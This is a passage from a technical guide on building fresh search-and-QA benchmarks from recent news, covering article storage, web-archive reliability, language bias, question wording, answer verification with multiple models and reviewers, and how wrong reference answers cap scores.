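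Grouping the copies is better than deleting them because the builder can then write questions from one version, use the earliest publication date in the group and accept any copy as a correct search result. Without that last step, a retriever can fail the test even though it has found the answer. Li and colleagues, for example, count a retriever as successful only if it returns the article the question came from, so finding the same story on another outlet's website is scored as a failure.

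### Storing articles and relying on web archives

Outlets edit articles after publishing them. Suppose Halvern's newspaper reports that the pier contract is worth 4 million, then corrects the figure to 4.6 million the next day. If the builder has stored only the web address, the old reference answer will no longer match the page, and a system that finds the correct figure will lose a point. The builder should save the text and record when it was captured. Wikipedia's edit history already keeps every earlier version with a date.

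Web archives offer another way to preserve articles. Zhang and colleagues downloaded LiveNewsBench's articles from services such as archive.today so that the text would remain stable. In early 2026, however, archive.today proved less dependable than it had seemed. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes how the site used its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with requests. On 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had also altered some archived pages, replacing one of the operator's own aliases with the name of the blog's owner. Two days later, Wikipedia's editors decided to remove their almost 700,000 links to the site. The German technology news site heise also covered the altered pages in *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

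The reported alterations concern a personal dispute, not the articles in LiveNewsBench, but they show that the operator can change a stored page without telling anyone. If the operator changed a stored source article, the reference answer could match the archived copy but contradict the original report.

Many publishers now limit access by the Internet Archive, a separate non-profit that runs the Wayback Machine. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) attributes the restrictions largely to concern that AI companies use the archive to obtain articles. A June 2026 story in Techdirt's *wayback machine* section cites a count of more than 340 local US news sites with such limits. The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today's publisher had introduced them earlier. Newspapers from all three are on LiveNewsBench's list of allowed outlets. The limits on local sites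 matter most for obscure events, which may have no other coverage.

Builders should keep their own copies and treat public archives as a backup. They can also publish a hash of each article, which is a short code calculated from its text. Changing even one letter changes the hash, so anyone with a copy can check whether it matches the original.

### Limits on crawling and copyright

Publishers can also block the software that collects articles or the AI agents being tested. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that website operators increasingly want to block bots that gather text for training or running AI models. Some companies are trying to write such limits into the internet's technical standards.

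If these blocks stop the builder from opening an outlet's pages, that outlet's stories never become questions, and the set leans towards news that is free to read. If the builder can open a page but the tested agent can't, the question may be unanswerable, which lowers the agent's score for reasons unrelated to its search skill. To prevent this, the builder can check that the agent's tools can open at least one page containing the answer.

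Copyright limits what the builder can share. It generally protects an article's wording but not its facts, so publishing a question, a short answer and a web address carries little risk. Publishing the full article is riskier. Li and colleagues release all the news that OKBench collects each day, which helps other researchers build a frozen corpus, but the outlets still own the text. AntiLeakBench faces fewer restrictions because Wikipedia's licence allows reuse. In the European Union, a 2016 court ruling found that even linking to an unauthorised copy can infringe copyright if done knowingly, which could apply to links to archived copies of paywalled articles.

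A builder who withholds the articles avoids most of these risks, but once the original pages disappear, other researchers can't calculate an oracle score or check a disputed answer.

### The bias towards English-language news

All the outlets on LiveNewsBench's list publish in English, and the list includes only the English sections of Der Spiegel and Le Monde. About 60 of the outlets are American, one is based in Latin America (Mexico News Daily) and none is based in Africa. OKBench's shorter list has no outlets based in Latin America or Africa.

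These sets can therefore include events elsewhere only if English-language journalists report them. This favours wars, disasters and elections over everyday local news. It also means a system can score well without searching in any other language.

The language of a test can change how systems rank. On EvoBrowseComp in June 2026, Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 came ninth of twelve models in English, with 23.0%, but tied for fourth in Chinese, with 30.5%. Kimi-K2.6 fell from fifth in English, with 31.0%, to seventh in Chinese, with 19.8%. A builder who used only the English half would have ranked Kimi-K2.6 well above DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it scored lower in Chinese. Language may not explain the whole difference, because the two halves contain different questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 helped to create both.

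The builder needs local sources in each language, because questions translated from English would still be about events from English-language news. Wu and colleagues can produce AntiLeakBench questions in many languages because Wikidata and Wikipedia are multilingual, although smaller editions of Wikipedia may be slower to record changes. For news, the builder can add local outlets and publish the number of questions from each country and language, so readers can see which parts of the world the score covers.

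## Writing questions that depend on the new event and have one answer

The builder has to find a fact that first became public inside the date window, then word the question so that it has only one answer. Articles about new events also contain background, estimates and quotations, and a careless builder can write a question about one of those instead.

Zhang and colleagues cover most of the requirements in their instructions to GPT-5.1, which writes LiveNewsBench's questions. A question must make sense to someone who has never seen the source articles, so it must name the people, organisations and places involved and give the date. Its answer must be a fact of a few words that a grader can compare with the reference answer, which excludes opinions and quotations. Only one answer should be defensible, and it shouldn't change later. It also shouldn't be possible to work out the answer from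 the question itself or from older information.

GPT-5.1 drafts several candidate questions from each group of articles and submits the best one, or skips the group if none is good enough. Its instructions inconsistently define old knowledge as anything from before January, March or April 2025, but the test set covers events from November and December. A question about a July 2025 event would therefore satisfy the instructions, even though a model with a later cutoff could have learned the answer in training. The instructions should state the start date of the period the test set covers.

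### Questions that reviewers rejected

OKBench's question "When was George Foreman born?", from March 2025, is clearly worded and has one correct answer, but that answer had been public for decades. The four options were 10 January 1949, 30 October 1974 and two dates after 2008, so even without remembering the date, anyone who knows that Foreman boxed in the 1970s can pick the right one.

For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues rejected the question "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?" because the holiday falls on 5 May every year and its name is Spanish for that date. They also rejected a question from April 2022 about which horse had won the 2021 Grand National, because the result was a year old.

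Another rejected OKBench question begins "As of March 22, 2025" and is about how many strains of the virus updated HPV shots protect against. The answer, nine, had been true of the newest HPV vaccine for about a decade. Li and colleagues tell the question-writing model to add "as of" and the article's date to questions about anything ongoing, but the date doesn't make the fact new. Reviewers also marked the question as ambiguous, presumably because "updated HPV shots" doesn't identify a product.

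A similar question asked for the date Pope Francis was admitted to hospital "as of March 22, 2025". The phrase suits a continuing situation, such as who holds an office, but each admission happens on a single date. The pope had entered hospital five weeks earlier, so the answer was not new. He had also had previous stays, and the date in the question did not specify which admission was meant.

These questions passed OKBench's automatic check because it covers only clarity. It flags references to the article, unclear dates, unnamed people and vague descriptions, but not questions that can be answered from older knowledge. When reviewers judged freshness as well as clarity, the share of questions they passed fell from 92% to 66%.

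Freshness can be hard to judge. One reviewer wondered how to date a bill whose text had been online since May but that journalists first covered in July. If the builder dates each question by when its answer first became public, questions about the bill's details date from May.

Zhang and colleagues include eight examples of bad questions in their instructions, each with an explanation. One gives the number of aid trucks due to enter Gaza each day and the length of a ceasefire phase, then asks for the total, so the solver only has to multiply 600 by 42. Another asks which analyst suggested that a tariff threat had pushed Thailand to accept mediation, although other analysts may have said the same. A third asks what Jamaica's minimum wage would be if the winner of the September 2025 election doubled it. A model trained on data that includes the old wage can double it without any information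 about the election.

A well-worded question can also have too few plausible answers. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of asking who won a US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, which a model has a 50% chance of guessing. Asking for the score would make a lucky guess much less likely. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. Indian markets usually quote gold per 10 grams and silver per kilogram, so the unit strongly suggests that the answer is gold.

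### Repairing a bad question

The Halvern pier question could have started out much worse. The table shows how a builder might improve it.

| Draft | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| According to the article, who got the contract? | The reader has no article and can't tell which contract this means. |
| Which firm is rebuilding the pier in Halvern? | There is no date, so the answer changes if the council replaces the firm. |
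| As of 15 October 2026, which firm is responsible for the pier in Halvern? | "Responsible" could mean the designer, the builder or a company that has maintained the pier for years. |
| In October 2026, which firm won the contract to rebuild Halvern's storm-damaged pier, which it first built in 1987? | A model that knows who built the original pier can answer without searching. |
| Which firm won the contract in October 2026 to rebuild Halvern's storm-damaged pier? | Nothing obvious. |

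In the final version, "rebuild" excludes the design contract and "storm-damaged" excludes earlier repairs. The test-set builder still has to ask a model the question with search turned off, because Osterlund Marine might be the obvious guess.

Including a date in a question can also prompt a system to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan gave five commercial models 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about widely known facts. A year or a word such as "recent" appeared in 58% of the news questions but in just one of the others. For the news questions, they added a point when a model searched and answered correctly, subtracted one in most cases when it didn't search, and divided the total by the number of questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. Questions with and without a cue may differ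 in other ways, so the cue may not explain the whole gap.

Time words in a question can cue a system to search. This matters if the test is meant to measure whether the system searches when it needs to, since users often leave the date out. For such a test, the builder can put the current date in the general instructions and write some questions without time words. If the instructions already require a search, the cue does little harm.

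### Multiple choice or short answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, and the options can leave one correct answer to a question that would otherwise have several defensible ones. But the options also help a model that doesn't know the answer. Li and colleagues tested the same models on OKBench with and without answer options. The table shows some of their results, all for models since replaced by newer ones.

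| Model | Closed-book, four options | Closed-book, short answer | Oracle, four options | Oracle, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.6% | 2.8% | 55.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1% | 4.6% | 59.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0% | 17.2% | 96.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 16.1% | 95.7% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 17.7% | 96.6% | 91.8% |

Without the article, GPT-4o scored 60.0% when given answer options and 17.7% when not. If it had known 17.7% of the answers and picked at random for the rest, it would have scored about 38% with options. The other 22 points must have come from clues in the options, such as implausible wrong answers.

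The format also affects the oracle scores. The two smallest models in the table scored 11 to 20 points higher when they could write a short answer instead of choosing from options, so their poor multiple-choice results were partly due to trouble with the format rather than with reading. The larger models lost 5 to 6 points, possibly because the grader rejected correct answers that didn't match the exact wording of the reference.

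Better options reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues ask for wrong options of the same type as the right one, with at least one that closely resembles it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan had a second model rate each option separately on a scale from 0 to 10, and kept a question only if the correct option scored at least 2 points higher than any other. This removes questions with two good answers, but it doesn't make the wrong options tempting. Their questions also had a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". When models without search chose one of the other four, they were right 69 to 79% of the time on facts they should not have known.

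Short answers are therefore the better choice for measuring search. Multiple choice remains useful for comparing retrievers paired with the same model, as in OKBench, because the options help the model about equally whichever retriever it uses.

### Single facts or several steps

A single-fact question needs one piece of information from one document. Its answer is easy to check, and errors are easy to diagnose. But if the first search result contains the answer, the question doesn't test whether an agent can plan a series of searches. Multi-hop questions can test this if the steps are necessary.

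Zhang and colleagues require each LiveNewsBench question to combine information from several articles in its group, so no single article is enough to answer it. Finding the same fact in two articles doesn't count. GPT-5.1 must quote the sentences it used and say which article each came from. One of the good examples asks how many payloads the two lunar landers on a SpaceX launch carried in total. The solver must find the number for each lander and add the two to get 16.

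The rule covers only the articles in the group, so another article on the web could give the total. Zhang and colleagues tested how many searches the questions need by changing the search limit while still allowing five page visits. With one search, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 each answered 62.5% of the questions. With seven, they answered 74.5% and 66.5%. Other models improved more, but several of these were open models that often broke the required output format when limited to one search.

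One search seems to be enough for most of the questions, at least for these two models from 2025. These questions may still need more than one article, because a single search can return several useful pages. A builder who wants to test planning should count the searches that good systems need as well as the source articles.

### Finding shortcuts with a graph

For EvoBrowseComp, Wang and colleagues convert each draft question into a graph whose points are people, things, places or their attributes and whose lines show how the question connects them. They use three kinds of connection. A projection follows a relation, for example from the Turing Award to its winners. An intersection keeps the members two sets share, such as Turing Award winners who are women. A complement takes everything outside a set, such as people who have never won the award.

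Suppose a builder asks, "In which town did the firm that won the October 2026 contract to rebuild Halvern's pier open a boatyard in November 2026?" One projection leads from the contract to Osterlund Marine, and another leads from Osterlund Marine to the town, say Port Ellery. If the builder adds that the town lies directly across the bay from Halvern, the graph gains a line from Halvern straight to the answer, and the solver can look at a map and ignore the contract. If the builder mentions a music festival unconnected to the firm or either town, the festival appears as an isolated point, so the clue is redundant.

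Standard graph software can find shortcuts and isolated parts in the graph. An agent then sends the question-writing agent instructions on what to fix and which kind of connection to add next. The process runs for at least five rounds and ends only when the graph has at least five lines and no shortcuts or isolated parts.

The graph shows only the connections stated in the question. If one newspaper report mentions both the pier contract and the boatyard, a single search could find the answer, and the graph would not show this. The builder can check by searching for the last part of the question alone, in this case marine firms that opened boatyards in November 2026.

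### Could older pages replace the recent ones?

A long question can contain a new fact that the solver doesn't need. *LiveBrowseComp* describes a test for this. Each question comes with a list of the web pages its writer used, and reviewers mark those published in the 90 days before the set was built. For each recent page, they look for an older page that supports the same clue. If they can replace every recent page, they discard the question.

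The worked example, the question about the eight-minute documentary from March 2026, lists three pages. One is from 2020 and explains a production company's name, so it needs no replacement. For the other two, both from 2026, reviewers search for earlier pages that give the film's title, release date and genres, and for earlier pages that describe its theme and the artist who directed and starred in it. The question passes if they can't replace at least one of the two.

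This shows that a complete solution needs recent information, but the answer may still be old. One published question asks for the year of a flaw in an email marketing tool. It compares the flaw's severity with that of a server flaw disclosed in 2026, so a solver who checks every clue needs a recent page. But the answer is 2020, and another clue is that the older flaw involved two PHP files with very similar names. A model that recalls the older flaw could answer without finding the server flaw.

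EvoBrowseComp avoids this weakness by requiring the last step to depend on a new fact. The best approach is to both require a new final answer and have reviewers check that older pages don't already contain it. This check takes a lot of work for multi-hop questions, but a single-fact question needs only one search restricted to dates before the window.

### Puzzle questions and what users ask

Writers of hard search tests often disguise the people and things in a question so that a single search won't identify them. The documentary question describes one production company as named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero, and the other as having a five-letter name that suggests independent film or music. The solver has to work out both names before finding the film. *LiveBrowseComp* also requires that the answer not appear in the first three pages of results from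 searching the question's text.

Wang and colleagues tell their agent to replace dates, places and well-known names with vaguer descriptions. Their English questions average 142 tokens. People who could use a browser but no AI assistant solved 22% of a sample within two hours and gave up on the rest. On LiveBrowseComp, people who had agreed to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up solved 31%.

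Neither test set takes its questions from real users. Most people who want to know about a film will name it if they can, and few would identify a company by its budgeting method instead of its name. Some users do ask questions like these, for example when they remember details of a film but not its title, and researchers and journalists may also have to combine obscure clues.

Everyday questions can be difficult even when they are plainly worded. Zhou and colleagues built RT-QA, a test set that includes questions such as whether a theatre has any performances tomorrow. The best of the eight models they tested in January 2026 scored 46.5%. Many systems read only the short extracts in the search results and never opened the website with the answer.

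Puzzle questions test how persistently an agent searches and how well it combines clues, but a score of 40% on them doesn't mean the system fails on 60% of ordinary requests. A test for a general audience should include plainly worded questions and report their score separately.

### Answers that change

The simplest way to handle questions whose answers may change is to exclude them. LiveBrowseComp's stability filter removes events whose answers could change within the 90-day window, including league standings and chart positions. Zhang and colleagues ask GPT-5.1 to label each answer as unlikely to change, likely to last a few years or likely to change within a year. They also tell it to avoid figures such as the number of victims. Adding a date to the question doesn't always solve the problem, because officials may later revise the count for that date.

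Exclusion keeps grading simple, but it removes some of the questions people most need search for, such as those about prices, weather and timetables.

Another policy is to keep the questions and update the answers by hand, as Vu and colleagues do for FreshQA. People can handle changes that software would struggle with, such as a disputed resignation. The drawbacks are cost and delay. If Halvern's mayor resigns on Tuesday and the maintainers update the answer on Friday, a system that names the new mayor on Wednesday is marked wrong, while one that still names the old mayor is marked right. Users should record when each system ran and grade it against the answer that was correct at that time.

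RT-QA follows a third policy and computes the answer during the test, using the program stored with each question. Zhou and colleagues write this as aₜ = Exec(w, t), where w is the program, t is the time of the test and aₜ is the correct answer at that time. For the theatre question, the program works out tomorrow's date, opens the theatre's website and extracts the performances listed for that day. The program and the tested system run at the same time, so "tomorrow" means the same date for both.

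### How RT-QA builds and repairs its programs

Zhou and colleagues start with a list of authoritative websites that update frequently. An agent based on Claude 4.5 examines a page, then writes a question about it and a program that finds the answer. It runs the program and compares the result with a screenshot of the page. If the program crashes, the agent gets the error message and tries again.

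The agent produced a program in 71% of its attempts, and 96.3% of those programs passed a manual check, so about 68 of every 100 attempts produced a usable program without further changes. People revised or discarded the rest and reviewed every final question-answer pair. The researchers estimate that writing and maintaining a program by hand takes about four hours, compared with three minutes of human work when the agent does most of it.

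The finished set has 320 questions, all in Chinese, although the published counts by difficulty add up to 322: 154 direct questions, 109 with one extra step and 59 with two or more. People wrote the harder versions by replacing a name with a description, as in the question about the summit's host city. The answer stays the same, so the same program works for all the versions.

A website redesign can break a program that looks for information in a particular part of the page. During the formal test in January 2026, about 5% of the programs needed repair, and a second agent fixed all of them after examining the changed pages. If 5% of the programs broke every week and nobody repaired them, only about half would still work after three months.

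Repairs begin when a program crashes, returns nothing or gives an obviously wrong answer, so a plausible wrong answer could go unnoticed. The theatre program reports no performances whenever it finds no matching entry, which could also happen if the website had changed. In the published example, a run on 31 October 2025 found no performances for 1 November, but a run the next day listed three under that same date. This may be a labelling error in the paper, but the first result would have looked the same if the program had failed. A safer program would confirm that it could read the calendar before reporting an empty day.

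Computed answers also depend on which website supplies the data. Two weather services may give different average temperatures for Beijing, so a system that uses a different service from the question writer could be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The question should name the source if the figure varies between sources, even though a question about a stable fact normally shouldn't depend on a particular article.

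Questions that mix old and current information test whether a system can keep the dates separate. One question asked what exhibitions were starting "this month" at the museum in the city where an institute had opened on 28 October 2025. The test took place in January 2026, but after finding the institute, an agent searched for exhibitions in October. Zhou and colleagues call this temporal confusion. It may explain why GPT-5.2 scored 43.2% on direct questions but only 38.0% on those with one extra step. The model scored 41.0% on questions with two or more extra steps, which may have forced it to plan more carefully.

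They tested this explanation by warning agents not to confuse a date they had found with the current date. On questions with one extra step, agents scored 40.4% with the warning on 20 January, but they had already scored 40.2% without it on 15 January. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that this confusion caused the dip. In a separate comparison, a similar warning raised Qwen3-235B's score from 28.2% to 30.6%.

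### False premises and missing answers

Some questions assume something untrue. For example, a test builder could ask, "Why did Halvern's council cancel its pier contract with Osterlund Marine in November 2026?" The correct answer is that the council did not cancel the contract. Such questions, which make up a quarter of FreshQA, test whether a system checks the user's claim or invents an explanation to fit it.

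A system can pass such a question about a recent event simply because it lacks information about the event. It may say that the contract doesn't exist, and a lenient grader could accept this as a correction. A model can also reject a true premise because its training data ended before the event. As an example of a possible grading error, Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that is asked when George Foreman died and responds that he is still alive.

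The builder can separate the two by writing questions in pairs. The partner of the cancellation question could ask why the council awarded the contract to Osterlund Marine in October 2026, if the newspaper gave a reason. A system should earn the point only if it handles both questions correctly. If it rejects both premises, it hasn't found the news, and accepting both means it hasn't checked them against the news. False premises also need dates, since the council might cancel the contract later.

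Other questions have a true premise but no answer in the available sources. If no document names the runner-up for the Halvern contract, a system asked for it should stop searching and say that it couldn't find the answer. On the live web, the builder can never be sure that the answer is missing, because an obscure council document may contain it. This is easier to control in a frozen corpus, where the builder can take an answerable question, remove every document that supports the answer and check that the remaining documents don't reveal it.

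*LiveBrowseComp*'s experiment with missing evidence came close to this, but it gave credit only for correct answers, not for admitting that the evidence was missing. To test for that, the builder should make "not enough information" the reference answer to questions with missing evidence and mix them with answerable ones. Otherwise, a system could get a perfect score by always giving that answer without searching. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found a similar tendency in Mistral Small, which didn't search on 152 of 191 answerable news questions and chose "not enough information" on 90 of them.

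## Checking the reference answers against public sources

Even a well-written question can have a reference answer with any of four problems, and each problem needs its own check. The table shows how each problem could affect the question about Halvern's pier, whose stored answer is "Osterlund Marine".

| What is wrong | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The source | The newspaper named the wrong firm. | Compare the article with independent sources. |
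| The answer drawn from the source | The article is right, but the model that wrote the question stored the name of the design firm. | Have another reader answer the question from the article. |
| The wording | "The pier contract" could mean the design or the building work. | Ask someone who hasn't seen the article what the question means. |
| The claim that no other answer fits | The council split the rebuilding between two firms. | Collect rival answers and test each one. |

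An answer that passes one check may still fail another. For example, if a newspaper article names the wrong firm, careful readers checking the answer against it will confirm the wrong answer.

### Reading the article again

To catch misreadings, Zhang and colleagues' LiveNewsBench has GPT-5.1 answer each question a second time from its group of articles, without seeing the stored answer. The model either gives an answer or replies that the articles don't contain one. The software keeps the question only if this answer agrees with the stored one. GPT-5.1 then checks the question against the writing rules, which the researchers reworded so that the model is less likely to repeat its earlier reasoning.

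A second reading by the same model can't reveal a mistake that the model makes both times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question to test whether consistent answers are correct. In one comparison on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, but 48% of those cases were wrong. Repeated errors are probably much rarer in LiveNewsBench, because finding a fact in a news article is easier than answering a GPQA question.

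A different model can also be used as the checker. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests whether systems decline questions they can't answer, uses Gemma 4 31B so that no model judges its own questions. Zhang and colleagues decided against using a different model because GPT-5.1 was the best reader in their setting. Other models often failed to find the right answer, so using them as checkers would have removed too many of the hard questions.

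A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps to compare the two options. Two models are both wrong about an item with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0. The researchers had pairs of models judge the same true-or-false claims. In one set of measurements, taken from the models' internal activity, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%.

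Suppose GPT-5.1 writes 1,000 questions and stores a wrong answer for 50 of them. The table compares three possible checkers, assuming that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The correlation of 0.8 for a repeated model is a guess.

| Checker | Error rate | ρ | Wrong answers kept | Right answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 5% | 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
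| An equally good model from another family | 5% | 0.26 | 15 | 35 |
| A weaker model from another family | 10% | 0.26 | 22 | 78 |

Zhang and colleagues have a point about weaker models, because the third checker discards 78 good questions, most of them probably hard. But checking with the same model catches only 10 of the 50 wrong answers. The best choice is an equally good model from another developer, if one exists, with a person settling the disagreements. In this example, the person would have to read 70 of the 1,000 questions and could keep the 35 good ones.

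People can also do the second reading. For OKBench, Li and colleagues gave each of four doctoral students 25 questions based on five news articles. The students guessed the answers, read the articles and answered again. All 100 of their second answers matched the reference answers. The students then judged whether the article supported each reference answer exactly, and one student disputed 12 that they had chosen themselves. That student later said they had been unsure about an article's date, and Li and colleagues attribute the disputes to the questionnaire's design.

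Finding no errors in 100 questions doesn't prove that the other 2,250 have none. If 3% of all the reference answers were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample also came from no more than 20 articles, so it is less informative than 100 questions from 100 articles.

### Confirming the facts elsewhere

OKBench's reviewers compared the answers only with the source articles. Li and colleagues warn that their software could spread misinformation if an outlet publishes a false story or one it later retracts.

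The cross-checking in EvoBrowseComp reduces this risk. Wang and colleagues give an agent each new fact in a short form, such as "Halvern council, awarded pier contract to, Osterlund Marine". The agent has to find at least two independent sources that confirm the fact, besides the original page. It then labels the fact "credible", "not credible" or "unclear", and the software keeps only credible facts.

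Older facts don't get this check, so an error in one could mislead a solver even if the final answer is correct.

The human check of EvoBrowseComp doesn't fully test the cross-checking, because reviewers compared the facts only with the pages the agent had used. A rumour repeated on one of those pages would still have passed.

A page sometimes fails to support a fact for technical reasons. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) builds questions from Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite. A language model checks whether each page supports its sentence, and a noticeable share of the pages don't. The cause is often that the site is offline, the software captured only part of the page or the evidence is in a video, and rarely that a Wikipedia editor made a mistake. Before discarding such a question, the builder should open the page and look for another copy.

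### Waiting for corrections

News outlets often correct their early reports, so a reasonable rule is to wait 14 days after an event before approving the reference answer, then check the sources again on the day the test set is released.

For the pier contract, reported on 14 October, the builder would approve the answer on 28 October at the earliest. The two-week wait is a judgement, but builders can measure the right period for their own sources by recording 200 answers on the first day and checking them again after 3, 7, 14 and 30 days. If 12 answers change in the first week, two in the second and none after that, two weeks is long enough.

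Some facts take longer to settle. The cause of an accident may remain uncertain until an official investigation ends, and a court may overturn a disputed election result months later. The builder should leave these out or wait for the final decision.

The waiting period makes the test less fresh. An edition released on 1 December could use events only up to 17 November. For a test renewed every quarter, the wait leaves out about 15% of the quarter's events, which the next edition can include. Developers also get two more weeks to add the news to a model, but this risk is small because training data usually end months before a model's release. A daily test such as OKBench couldn't wait two weeks without losing its main advantage. Its builders could publish each edition immediately, check it again two weeks later and recalculate the scores without the questions whose answers had changed.

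### Counting independent sources

Waiting doesn't help if every outlet copied the same mistake and nobody corrected it. The builder should therefore count independent sources rather than websites. Two reports are independent only if each outlet obtained the fact for itself, for example from an interview, a document or a reporter at the event. All versions of one news agency story count as one source, as do all articles based on one press release.

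Suppose seven websites report that Osterlund Marine won the Halvern contract. One belongs to the local newspaper, five carry an agency's version of the newspaper's story, and the seventh is a trade magazine that cites the newspaper. They count as one source because they all rely on the newspaper's story, and the council's minutes would count as a second.

Comparing the texts will find most direct copies, but a rewritten story may share few word sequences with the original, so a reviewer should also look for credits to another outlet, identical quotations and shared errors, such as the same misspelled name.

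Two independent sources are a sensible minimum for most facts. For a decision by an official body, the body's own record is enough. The council's minutes are enough to confirm who won the contract, because the council awarded it. A press release from Osterlund Marine would not be enough, since the company could announce a deal before the council approved it.

This rule also delays some questions and excludes others. If the council doesn't publish its minutes until 11 November, the question will be four weeks old before the builder can approve it. Many obscure events never get a second independent report, so the rule would shift the test towards prominent events, whose details models can guess more easily. One compromise is to keep single-source questions, label them and report scores with and without them.

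### Looking for other valid answers

Search agents can help find other valid answers to a question, although no check can prove that only one exists. Wang and colleagues have six models answer each EvoBrowseComp question three times. If more than 80% of the 18 answers (at least 15) agree with each other but differ from the reference, the researchers assume the question has more than one valid answer and drop it. The matching answers must therefore come from at least five of the six models.

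The rule doesn't show whether the models all made the same mistake, gave a second valid answer, or were right where the reference answer is wrong. Dropping the question makes sense in the last two cases, but if the models all made the same mistake, the builder loses a good, difficult question.

Language models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options, where two models that are both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. The models agreed more often than that, especially if they were accurate or came from the same developer. Two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority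 vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Models have more ways to be wrong when they write their own answers, so they should make the same mistake less often. But a misleading page near the top of the search results could still fool most of them. Wang and colleagues' six models also include two from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are less varied than six unrelated models would be.

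The 80% threshold can also miss valid answers. If a question has two valid answers and the models find them equally often, each appears about nine times out of 18. That is only 50%, so the question stays in the test.

In *LiveBrowseComp*, four models with search tools answer each question eight times, and human reviewers check every alternative answer against all the conditions in the question. They remove the question if even one alternative fits, however often it appeared. For the question about the eight-minute documentary, the sample task sheet lists the alternative titles "The Diaspora Project", "Zero Based" and "Homecoming". This review separates valid alternatives from shared mistakes, but it can't find an answer that none of the models suggested.

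*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test that includes questions about historical financial statistics, also uses AI agents to produce alternative answers. People then use these to recheck both the question and the reference answer. A builder with less time for review could limit this recheck to questions where at least two models give the same alternative.

### What human reviewers reject

Human reviewers still find faults in questions that have passed automatic checks, although the rejection rates depend on what they were asked to check.

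| Test set | Questions checked | Result | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNewsBench, first reviewer | About 235 | About 15% rejected | Broken writing rules or conflicts with the articles |
| LiveNewsBench, second reviewer | 100 | 19% rejected | The same |
| OKBench, wording | 200 | 92% clear | Ambiguous questions |
| OKBench, answers | 100 | All correct | None |
| EvoBrowseComp | 400 | 87.8% passed all three checks | Errors in the supporting facts (5.8%); questions that were unclear or didn't match the facts (9.2%) |
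| IRB | 200 | 94.5% passed | Badly formed questions (5%); an invalid answer (0.5%) |

The first LiveNewsBench reviewer was one of the authors and could accept or reject questions but not edit them. The second was a researcher from outside the project, and the two agreed on 92% of the 100 questions they both reviewed. If the author rejected 15 of these, the eight disagreements could be two questions that only the author rejected and six that only the outside researcher rejected. The outside researcher would then have rejected six of the 85 questions the author accepted, or about 7%. The human-checked part of LiveNewsBench probably still contains some doubtful questions.

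Reviewers agreed less about ambiguity in OKBench. Two people read each of 40 questions, and they never both called the same question ambiguous. One reviewer's opinion about wording is therefore weak evidence, so it is worth having two people read each question separately.

The two research team members who reviewed EvoBrowseComp also checked whether each answer followed from the supporting facts, and all 400 did. But an answer can follow from a false fact, so this doesn't show that all 400 answers were true.

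### Why a rejected question may have a correct answer

A question can fail a quality check for reasons other than a wrong answer. In IRB, 10 of the 11 rejected questions were badly formed and one had an invalid answer. OKBench's question about George Foreman's birth date failed because the answer was old information, although the date was correct.

A broken link can also cause a rejection. In LiveBrowseComp's sample review of the documentary question, two reviewers pass it, but the third fails it because a page about a production company returns an error, even though the film's title is correct. A fourth reviewer then tries the page again and, if it still doesn't load, looks for the same fact elsewhere.

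The LiveNewsBench scores also suggest that many rejected questions had usable answers. The full test set has 340 questions, including the 200 that the author approved. If the rejected questions stayed in the full set, the other 140 consist of about 35 rejected questions and 105 that the author never read. At the same rejection rate, about 16 of the unread questions would also fail, for a total of 51 doubtful questions. In tests from around the end of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% on the approved questions and 83.0% on the full set, so it answered about 118 of the other 140 correctly. Even if it got the remaining 89 questions all right, it would have matched the reference answer on at least 29 of the 51 doubtful ones.

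GPT-4.1 scored 72.5% on the approved questions and 69.1% on the full set. Zhang and colleagues take the similar scores on the two sets as evidence that their automatic checks work well. But the approved questions make up more than half of the full set, so this comparison understates the difference between them and the other questions. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it scored only about 64% on the remaining 140.

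Builders should record why each question failed, using the four faults in the first table and separate labels for outdated facts and broken links. Otherwise, nobody can tell how many reference answers were wrong.

### How wrong answers limit the score

A perfect system loses a point whenever the reference answer is wrong. It can also lose a point when a question has two valid answers and the builder has stored only one. Let w be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, and u the share with a correct reference answer and one other valid answer. If the system chooses between two valid answers at random, its expected score is

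1 − w − u/2.

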